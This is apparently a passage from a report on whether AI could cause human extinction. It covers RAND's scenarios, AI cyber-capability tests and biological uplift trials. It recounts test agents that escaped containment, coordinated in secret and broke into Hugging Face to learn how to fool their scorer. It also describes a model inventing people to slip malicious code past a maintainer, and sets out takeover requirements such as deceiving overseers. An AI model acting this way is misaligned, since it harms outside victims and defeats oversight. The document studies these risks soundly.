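The team was much less confident about disease. Vermeer writes that even if a pathogen killed 99.99 per cent of people, a few thousand of the 800,000 survivors would be enough to revive the species. But he adds that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. People would isolate themselves, and an AI would have to reach those communities too. The team could not decide whether this was a likely extinction risk and wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

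Forecasters give engineered pandemics from any source a low chance of causing extinction, but they disagree widely on how low. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* uses the tournament's forecasts to estimate the chance that an engineered pandemic, if it happened, would cause extinction. The estimate is 0.2 per cent using forecasts from superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, and 3.9 per cent using forecasts from specialists in the field. Both estimates depend on the paper's assumptions about when the danger begins and how steady it is. Neither measures how much AI helps an attacker, which requires evidence from laboratory studies.

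Of the scenarios, heating the planet came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Vermeer thinks people would survive ordinary climate change, if necessary by moving to the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic produced each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people. The report calls this "a true extinction threat", but says it is unclear what part AI would play in it.

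This result is a problem for the sceptic's argument, which depends on the known means of destruction being too weak to kill everyone. These gases may be strong enough, though no army counts them as a weapon. The result also gives little support to worries about AI, since a determined government could in principle make the same gases without AI. Vermeer writes that "we humans don't need AI's help to destroy ourselves".

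### What an AI would need

Vermeer thinks an AI would need four things to kill everyone. It would need the aim of causing extinction, control over the physical systems involved, and the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it and hiding what it was doing. It would also need to keep running after its human maintainers had died, because it would still have to kill the survivors of the first attack. He finds it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

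The last requirement is a serious obstacle for any present system. The RAND team imagined an AI spreading disease and concluded that, once enough people had died, the infrastructure it runs on would almost certainly shut down. Power stations and data centres need technicians, and an AI that killed them would soon lose its electricity. The obstacle would be smaller if robots could do the maintenance. It also wouldn't stop an AI whose goals didn't require it to survive the attack, provided the attack needed no follow-up.

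The first requirement is easier to dispute. People could supply the aim and use AI to carry it out, as Nielsen fears a group like Aum Shinrikyo would. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that catastrophe does not require an explicit intention to harm people, since it could come from misalignment, organisational failure or competition to deploy systems quickly. They include irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, neither of which requires anyone to hunt down the last survivors. RAND's claim that extinction requires intent applies only to its three scenarios. In Bostrom's paper clip story, an AI kills everyone as a side effect of making paper clips.

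RAND also judged each method mostly on its own, although it recognized that an attacker could combine them. It says a disease would not have to stay more than 99 per cent lethal if nuclear strikes followed on the places where people survived. It adds that a much smaller population, without a functioning society, might not survive the next natural disaster. The numbers for each method alone are therefore a weak guide to what a capable attacker could do with several, though the attacker would also have to take control of more systems without anybody noticing.

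### Why AI stays out of launch decisions

In a widely publicised study from King's College London, language models chose nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated international crises. The result appeared to support the fear, familiar from films, that AI could start a nuclear war by taking over the launch button. The commentator in AI Frontiers accepts the result but doubts that it matters much, because no government is likely to give a language model that choice.

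Part of the reason is that a launch system would have to resist an enemy who fed it false data, and making AI robust against such manipulation has proved very hard. There are also no past nuclear wars to train it on. Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch.

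The commentator puts more weight on politics than on laws and agreements, which can change. Leaders do not give up the most important decision they will ever face, and authoritarian leaders are even less likely to do so than elected ones. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can order a launch. A study of more than 9,000 requests for AI projects from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. The armed forces also have little to gain from using AI this way, because they choose most nuclear targets in advance and AI is most useful for finding targets that move.

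This is a good argument that governments won't deliberately hand the launch decision to AI, but RAND considered two other routes. An AI might deceive the people who decide, with propaganda about an enemy's intentions or with false technical signals, such as a fake warning. It might also break into the systems that control the weapons. Keeping AI out of the chain of command does not prevent either. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), RAND considers both serious risks and declines to call them existential only because it thinks humanity would survive a single nuclear winter.

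### How AI could still bring nuclear war closer

Maas, Matteucci and Cooke rate the connection between AI and nuclear weapons as much more dangerous than drone swarms, and describe six ways it could make escalation more likely. The commentator in AI Frontiers also expects AI to raise the risk of nuclear war through arms racing, misjudgement and speed, with people making the decisions.

In older arms races, a country could fall behind and still feel fairly safe. Germany launched 17 large warships between 1908 and 1912 to Britain's 29, yet its navy remained a threat throughout the First World War. China has about 600 warheads to the United States' 3,700 and still deters it. With AI, leaders appear to believe that whoever leads may stay ahead permanently, so each advance by a rival looks to them like an emergency. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* argues that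 if such a race between two nuclear states became military, it would raise the chance of a first strike. The danger could grow if one side got better at reading the other's secrets or protecting its own.

Misjudgement comes partly from deception. Leaders of the United States and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, have already reacted to AI-generated images online and passed them on. A rival's strength in AI is also harder to estimate than its number of ships or missiles. In the 1950s Americans believed in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Neither gap existed, but according to the commentator, belief in them helped bring on the Cuban Missile Crisis. Two sides' military AI systems will probably first clash directly in a real conflict, before either side has had a chance to learn how the systems affect each other.

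Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and decide what to do. New gliding missiles, such as Russia's Avangard, steer around sensors and defences, so warning comes later and the time to decide falls below ten minutes. The commentator attributes this partly to AI-enabled navigation, but a manoeuvrable missile would shorten the warning time whatever software guided it, so it is hard to say how much of the change is due to AI.

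The evidence for these three mechanisms is mostly historical analogy. It makes them believable, but nobody can derive a numerical probability from it. All three work through people who remain in charge, which suggests that AI could be dangerous without controlling a weapon.

### The reply that an AI in control has no deadline

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns about these risks, thinks RAND asked the wrong question. It argues that conquerors seldom kill everyone they want to rule. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01 per cent of the country's 9 million people. An AI that took control of humanity by killing a similarly small share could later kill everyone else by any method and over any length of time.

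If the premise is true, this answers much of RAND's case. Scattered communities are hard to kill when they know an attack is under way and have time to hide. But a ruler with decades to spare could stop people from leaving, keep its technicians alive until it had machines to replace them, and make its gases openly once nobody could intervene.

Rotterdam is weaker support than it looks. The Dutch surrendered to an army that was already fighting in their country and could bomb more cities, and an AI would first have to acquire similar power. The occupation also ended after five years, because other countries defeated the occupier. The Observatory could fairly reply that if an AI controlled the whole world, nobody could liberate it, but the example would then not support the claim that such control would last. Applying the same ratio of deaths to population to eight billion people gives about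 a million deaths, the least that Maas and colleagues would count as a global catastrophe. One city's bombing cannot establish a general rule, but the figure shows how much lower the Observatory's threshold is.

A commenter on the post complained that this changes the question, since RAND had set out to study methods of killing, and asked for a concrete example of how an AI would do it. The authors answered with possibilities, such as ordering one part of the population to kill another, and pointed out that past genocides needed little technology. All of these possibilities assume that the AI has already taken control. The authors admit that their case is speculative and depends on whether a reader finds such a scenario plausible. Their reply shows that the limits RAND found on killing are not limits on an AI that already rules, but neither the reply nor RAND's numbers show whether an AI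 could gain that control, with or without weapons.

### Why greenhouse gases and not warheads?

An essay in Breakthrough Journal objects that RAND was inconsistent. RAND's team ruled out nuclear extinction because there are too few warheads, but allowed that an AI might secretly take over enough industry to heat the planet. The essay argues that an AI able to do that could presumably make more warheads too.

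They are right that RAND treated the two cases differently, taking the number of warheads as fixed but letting the quantity of gas grow. Its conclusion on nuclear war holds only for "existing constraints", and an AI with the industrial power the gas scenario requires might not face those constraints.

There are still reasons to treat the gases and warheads differently. Ordinary chemical plants can make the gases, whereas warheads need fissile material, which is scarce and which governments guard closely. The gases also spread through the whole atmosphere and heat everywhere people live, so nobody would have to find them. A warhead destroys one area, so however many an AI built, it would still have to find the survivors or rely on soot and fallout to reach them. More warheads would mean more deaths, but nobody in this exchange has calculated how many it would take to kill everyone.

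Breakthrough's point is a stronger objection to the gas scenario. RAND's calculation shows that the gases could make the planet uninhabitable, but not that anyone could make them in secret. If an AI needed 300 million tonnes, production would take thirty years even at 10 million tonnes a year, and The Sociable describes a plan in which the AI stockpiles everything before releasing it. For those thirty years, it would have to hide the factories, raw materials and storage tanks from the people working with them. An AI that could do this would already have a good deal of control over the world's industry, and would probably have easier ways to do harm.

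### When some people survive

RAND found that a nuclear war using every existing warhead would probably leave some people alive. Vermeer still calls such a war cataclysmic, and Breakthrough puts the deaths at hundreds of millions, perhaps billions. Breakthrough argues that extinction is the wrong standard for AI safety, because a nuclear holocaust is unthinkable whether or not anybody survives it.

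Suppose the chance of a large nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, that such a war would kill a billion people, and that AI raises the chance to 1.5 per cent. With these invented figures, AI adds 5 million expected deaths a year without any new weapon or any increase in the number of people existing weapons could kill. AI could therefore be a major danger even if it cannot cause extinction through nuclear war.

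When the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022, it was concerned with more than extinction. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), who assessed the risks for RAND in response to the act, consider events that would set back civilisation worldwide as well as those that could end the species. A global setback can become worse if the survivors cannot rebuild, so Sienicki and Sienicki include whether the capacity to recover is preserved among the factors that determine how severe an AI disaster would be.

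People who warn about AI can make the opposite mistake and treat every disaster as the end of humanity. In its essay comparing AI to nuclear winter, CISAC warns that careless comparisons between AI and a nuclear attack encourage the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race more dangerous. Someone who thinks only about extinction may also overlook measures that would save many lives but wouldn't prevent extinction.

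Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases, better surveillance for pandemics and more research on AI safety. The first three would reduce the harm that any attacker could do with the known means, with or without AI. He opposes shutting down AI development because he thinks its likely benefits are too large to give up over a very uncertain risk. The Existential Risk Observatory says that the ways AI could cause nuclear war need managing urgently, and that it would be irresponsible to wait and see.

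## Measuring what AI adds to cyberattacks

AI agents have already broken into real computer systems, so readers can use events as well as forecasts to judge whether AI cyberattacks could do harm that existing weapons cannot. The baseline is what hackers achieved without these agents.

### What hackers did before AI agents

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, remains the best-known cyberattack on physical equipment. It changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz until they broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that the worm may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never acknowledged it. No deaths are known to have resulted. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity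 to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours by working the switches by hand.

NotPetya did far more financial damage. In June 2017 attackers hid destructive software in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The software spread around the world within hours, wiping computers at companies such as the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. A White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion, but investigators have not attributed a death to it.

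The clearest link between hacking and a death comes from June 2024, when criminals disabled the systems of Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. King's College Hospital's managers later confirmed that the attack caused a long wait for a test result, which contributed to a patient's death. Similar delays may have caused other, uncounted deaths, but the known death toll from decades of hacking is tiny compared with that of any major conventional weapon.

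The baseline is therefore high for damage and low for deaths, but it also depends on the attacker. Stuxnet used four previously unknown flaws in Windows, and its makers must have known the plant's equipment in detail. Almost no one but a few governments could have done this.

### How testers measure an AI attacker

Most cyber tests have an AI system work alone and judge its performance against the time a skilled human would need, rather than comparing attackers who have AI with attackers who don't. The result shows how much expertise the system can replace, but how much it helps attackers depends on their skill. It lets someone who would have failed at the first step carry out the whole attack, while it saves a team of professionals some time.

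The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 the Anthropic model completed them 73 per cent of the time.

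These challenges test one skill at a time, but a real attack requires dozens of steps in the right order. AISI therefore built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 computers. An attacker must complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

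Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May, a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, two equally good models could easily differ by three successes. The improvement over earlier models is more convincing, because none of them ever finished.

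The later version also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. That range includes operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment, so it is closer than the corporate range to an attack that could hurt somebody. The April version had failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the attempt didn't properly test it on the industrial ones. Newer models have since improved on the corporate range, where The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete all 32 steps.

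Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company's network. AISI told the model to attack and gave it network access at the start. Nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The test also understates what the model can do in one respect, because AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and performance was still rising at that limit.

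### How quickly the results are improving

AISI tracks progress with a measure called a time horizon. This is the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80 per cent of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. In a year, a one-hour horizon would grow to nearly three hours at the first rate and almost six at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

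Measurement is difficult partly because the test has become too easy for the models. Only six of its tasks take human experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight limit on tokens. The task lengths are also rough, because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

Other measurements also show rapid growth. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, tested ten security professionals and found that the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI used figures from the research non-profit METR to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general. The three groups of tasks differ, so the trend is unlikely to come from a quirk of AISI's tests.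 But all three measurements use the same basic method, so a flaw in that method would affect them all. They also don't measure harm, and a model that can do six hours of an expert's work does not cause six times as much damage as one that can do a single hour.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. Some of the agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records without payment.

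Starting on 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each of them isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to leave messages for one another. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 that were active on this message board while the attack was under way, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in.

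OpenAI reported that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets and took full control of at least one machine. They also got administrator-level access to a connected group of servers, saw some internal data, downloaded four private collections of code and broke into one other company's service. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face counted tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. The breach was serious, but nobody has reported physical damage or injury.

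The agents do not seem to have been trying to harm Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) described the attack as a search for answers to the test, and reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's own account, told readers the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues give a different explanation for the attack. OpenAI had accidentally set many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they wrongly expected the automated scorer to check whether they had used the intended method. Hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

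Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They took part anyway, apparently because they expected it to help the other agents cheat. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, but the three investigators wrote that it had removed nothing else important except where they noted it.

### Other attacks on real systems in 2026

Later that month, AISI had an incident of its own. It had tested seven models on a hacking challenge, in 122 runs altogether, with internet access and without the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unrequested actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept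 it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alarm and has found no resulting harm, but it wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had kept the actions from succeeding.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes these actions as part of a growing series of disclosures. All of those cases began in tests, and nobody had told the agents to attack the outside systems they reached.

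Criminals and spies have deliberately used commercial models in cyberattacks. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* describes an attacker who used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. The attacker set the tasks and let the models work out the steps. The attack compromised about 400 million records, including tax, patient and electoral data. A Chinese-speaking group used teams of agents to target about 50 organisations worldwide. In a month, the agents found more than a dozen previously unknown flaws in network equipment.

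These cases show that AI is now used in serious real-world attacks. They are weaker evidence that AI made the attackers more capable, because nobody knows how much they would have achieved without it.

### Were the agents dangerous, or only badly contained?

Sceptics have a good explanation for the incidents that began in tests. The Breakthrough Journal essay traces the agents' conduct at Hugging Face to their training and to old hacking methods. It argues that every prominent case has involved models in settings designed to push them to their limits. It compares these tests to test flights, which usefully reveal faults in a prototype but do not show that airliners are about to crash.

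OpenAI's chronology supports the complaint about weak isolation. A monitoring tool flagged the agents' activity on 27 June, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July the company found that agents had taken over part of its research systems. It shut that part down, closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing two days later. The events that led to the Hugging Face attack began the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

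Some commentators asked whether the incidents were publicity stunts, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. That is hard to believe of the Hugging Face attack, because the victim disclosed it first, before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose model was responsible, and the outside investigators read the transcripts.

People who are worried reply that speed, numbers and unrequested action are what has changed. Early on the morning of 11 July, an agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon another was running commands on them. Few criminal groups could put 700 people on one target over a weekend. The 700 agents were less effective than 700 hackers would be, since they duplicated a lot of work and sometimes fell into conflict. But copies of a model are cheap, and a group that finds one good agent useful can run hundreds. One of the three investigators,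 writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last such warning.

The two sides also disagree about the remedy. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. Better isolation would be enough if weak isolation were the only cause, but AISI's incident suggests that it is not, because the agents did not have to escape from anything. Impossible tasks do not fully explain the agents' behavior either, since in some runs the agent behaved this way even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

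However, AISI had never told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and later tests suggest that such an instruction helps a lot. AISI tested OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, in simulated challenges with no connection to real networks. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the model attacked software projects outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it. This thirtyfold reduction supports the sceptics. The remaining rate is still worrying for a company that runs thousands of agents, since a rate of 0.4 per cent would mean 40 attacks in 10,000 runs. Both rates may be different on real systems, because Astra often recognised that it might be in a simulation.

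### Applying the four meanings of "adds"

The attacks so far have produced no new kind of effect. Before any of these models existed, human hackers had stolen data, taken over servers and hidden malicious code in software that other people install, and Stuxnet had shown that software could break machinery.

Nor have these attacks had a larger effect than earlier ones. The Hugging Face breach was much less destructive than NotPetya. The theft of 400 million Mexican records was very large, but the 2013 Yahoo theft affected three billion accounts. Even the takeover of the internet by a swarm of agents that Amodei warns about may not cost more than earlier attacks. The Associated Press described the possible damage as billions of dollars, and NotPetya cost more than ten billion. In the Los Angeles Times article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who advises OpenAI on frontier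 risks, dismisses the industry's doomsday arguments as science fiction. Other experts in the article call a takeover of the whole internet far-fetched because the network is so divided.

The evidence for cheaper or wider access is much stronger. Anyone can download and modify open-weight models, and their developers cannot monitor how people use them. These models trail the best closed models by only 4 to 7 months in AISI's cyber tests, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of one long attempt at the 32-step range at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being Chinese open models. An expert who charged $100 an hour would cost $2,000 for the estimated 20 hours needed to finish the range. None of these four models finished it, so for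 now the saving applies to only part of an attack.

Defenders can use the same models. In August, OpenAI gave approved security professionals a version of GPT-5.6, which found previously unknown flaws in the engine behind Google Chrome. Google then fixed them. Defenders have a few months to make such repairs before open models catch up. AISI's tests cannot show whether attackers or defenders gain more, because they measure attack without any defence.

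The incidents also give some support to the fourth meaning, an agent that chooses its own targets. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, or told Mythos 5 to deceive a software maintainer. This meaning also requires the agent to persist while its operators try to stop it, and the evidence for that is mixed. OpenAI closed one route in early July, and agents in later runs found another. But neither OpenAI nor AISI reported that the agents resisted being shut down. The agents were also using unauthorised means to pursue the task they had been set, or at least a passing mark, so the evidence that they chose new victims is clearer than the evidence that they chose new goals.

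### Well-defended systems and loss of life

AISI's ranges don't show how well models would do against strong defences, and the newest results only partly show this. In September OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines that level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

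In OpenAI's tests, Astra took 29 hours to exploit a web browser and run commands on the computer it was running on. The test copy of the browser lacked some usual protections, but Astra adapted its attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account. These attacks are difficult, and they show that AI can exploit well-maintained software as well as neglected software.

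Astra's results in outside tests were more modest. It solved 86 of 226 challenges set by the security laboratory Irregular, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Gooding reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target and that neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI warns that Astra may have seen some of the flaws in ExploitBench, a public test of attacks on known browser flaws, during training, which weakens the evidence from its perfect score. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used another that it remembered. On a newer set of flaws, disclosed after its training data ended, Astra still did much better than Sol.

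A power grid is also very different from a browser in a test, because its operators can notice an intrusion, disconnect the affected systems and run the equipment by hand, as the Ukrainian engineers did. None of these tests included such operators, and none of this year's incidents involved an agent taking over a well-defended power or water system.

There is even less evidence on deaths. In the formula for expected harm, AI appears to increase the number of capable attackers and their chance of success, but the known deaths per successful cyberattack are close to zero. If 10,000 successful attacks in a year led to two deaths, a twentyfold increase in attacks of the same kind would lead to 40. To kill on a large scale, attackers would have to cause a different kind of failure, such as the loss of power or clean water across a whole region for weeks. Cooling Tower, the closest test of this,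 measures whether a model can get through an undefended network, but not how many people would be hurt or how soon engineers would restore the service. AISI is now building ranges with active defences, which should at least show whether models can get that far against defenders.

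## Measuring what AI adds to biological attacks

Unlike a drone or a warhead, a contagious pathogen copies itself. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to about a million new cases in the twentieth round of infection and about a billion in the thirtieth. Real epidemics slow down long before that, as people become immune or keep apart, but the attacker doesn't have to do anything more for the infection to spread. Biology is the hardest case for the sceptic because the harm does not depend on the size of the attacker's arsenal, so a small group could in principle kill as many people as a nuclear state.

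Natural disease has killed on that scale. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* cites estimates that smallpox killed five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520. But some biological weapons, such as anthrax, hardly ever pass from person to person, so the harm from an attack depends on how much the attacker makes.

Killing everyone would still be very hard. In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh notes that Covid-19 killed less than 1 per cent of humanity, and the Black Death a little over a third of Europe's population. Viruses that spread easily also tend to be less deadly. Walsh calls this a rule of biology and says very deadly viruses kill their hosts before they can spread, but there are exceptions. Smallpox spread well and killed about three in ten of the people it infected, and a virus that spreads before its victims feel ill can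 kill them later with little effect on transmission. A designed pathogen would not have to follow the tendency either, which is partly why RAND's team could not rule out extinction by engineered disease.

### Skill, materials and testing

Transformer quotes David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that works on long-term risks, as saying that the first question about terrorism is "why there is so little of it". Most people do not want to commit terrorism, and those who do rarely have the biological training. Amodei worries that AI could supply that training.

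Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, gives the strongest reason to doubt this. An attack requires many steps to succeed in sequence, and AI mostly helps with the early ones, such as research and planning, while the rest are physical. If there are seven steps and each has a 50 per cent chance of working, the whole plan has a less than 1 per cent chance of success.

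The conclusion depends on how AI changes the steps. If AI made two of the seven certain and left the others alone, the chance of success would rise from 0.8 to 3.1 per cent, which is still low. If it raised every step from 50 to 70 per cent, the chance would be 8.2 per cent, about ten times the original. Even without AI, an attacker who gets two independent attempts at each 50 per cent step would succeed 13 per cent of the time. Olvera is right that help with planning does little by itself. But modest gains at every step would multiply, so the question is whether AI helps with laboratory work.

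Materials are another barrier, because most people who want synthetic DNA have to order it, and suppliers can refuse a suspicious order. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) call this step a critical control point between a design on a computer and a physical organism. They also warn that screening has relied heavily on similarity to known dangerous sequences, while AI can design sequences that do the same job but look different.

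Finally, an attacker needs to know whether the weapon works. Nobody can find out whether a new virus spreads through a human population without releasing it into one.

### Helping novices and helping experts

AI could help novices do what trained scientists already can, or help experts make a new pathogen. In the formula for expected harm, helping novices would mainly increase the number of capable attackers, while helping experts could increase the number of deaths per attack. Even a sceptic who thinks AI adds to the harm only if it leads to new weapons would have to count a new pathogen.

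As with cyberattacks, how much AI helps depends on who uses it. Chan and colleagues expect lone attackers to gain information and help with troubleshooting but still have too little practical skill. Organised groups can pool their skills and equipment to act on the same information. State programmes probably gain the least in percentage terms because they are already capable, but they are large enough that even a small improvement could matter more than anything an amateur gains.

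### What tests on novices found

Early studies found little evidence that AI helps people plan biological attacks. In an OpenAI study of 100 people, GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage over the internet alone, too small to distinguish from chance. RAND compared attack plans teams wrote with and without a language model and found no significant difference in how workable they were.

Models have since become very good at written questions about laboratory problems. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading virologists averaged 22 per cent on parts of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions. Novices using AI scored 28 per cent, and the latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent on their own. Some of the gap between the novices and the models alone may come from differences between models, but it also suggests that novices do not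 use a model's full abilities.

A written test cannot show whether someone can do the laboratory work, so the non-profit Active Site ran a randomised trial from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. It recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks represented the stages of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Nobody told either group how to do the tasks.

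Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person is no evidence that AI made people worse at the tasks. There were some signs that AI helped at earlier stages, as the AI group got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. In the task that most people completed, 69 per cent of the AI group and 55 per cent of the other group succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

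### Why the trial leaves the question open

The organisers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and chose the number of participants on that basis. With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

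They then combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. At the bottom of that range, AI would make them about a quarter less likely to succeed, and at the top, more than two and a half times as likely. The team did this analysis after the main result, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

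A fivefold or tenfold effect now looks unlikely for these models and participants. An effect of two and a half times is still plausible, and it would be large in terms of expected deaths. The trial therefore shows neither that AI helps novices much nor that it is harmless when they use it.

One of the organisers, writing for METR (2026), reports that the result still surprised most experts and superforecasters and led several to lower their estimates of the current risk. Forecasters had predicted success rates of 12 and 27 per cent. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* adds that they would associate a fivefold effect in a future trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They seem to think that much of what prevents such outbreaks lies outside the laboratory.

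The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways and more difficult in others. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. But they could not ask another person for help or study outside the sessions. Two in five of the AI group never showed the model a picture of their work, and a determined attacker would probably try harder.

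### Bad hands or bad advice?

The obvious explanation for the result is that laboratory work takes practical skill, which is hard to learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos, likewise measures uplift by whether novices become able to do the work, since knowing about it is not enough.

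Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, offer another explanation. Their team, from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and from RAND, went back to the participants' notebooks and chat records. One task included a choice that people could make at a computer before touching any equipment. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, and only 12 of them finished the task, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right choice and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve out of 29 is 41 per cent, about twice the rate implied by the original count.

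So the models' mistakes explain part of the failure, and Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make them. That is a good reason to expect a larger effect today, but nobody has tested this by giving the newer models to novices in a laboratory. The 29 may also have been more able than the other participants, in which case correct advice would help the others less than the 41 per cent suggests.

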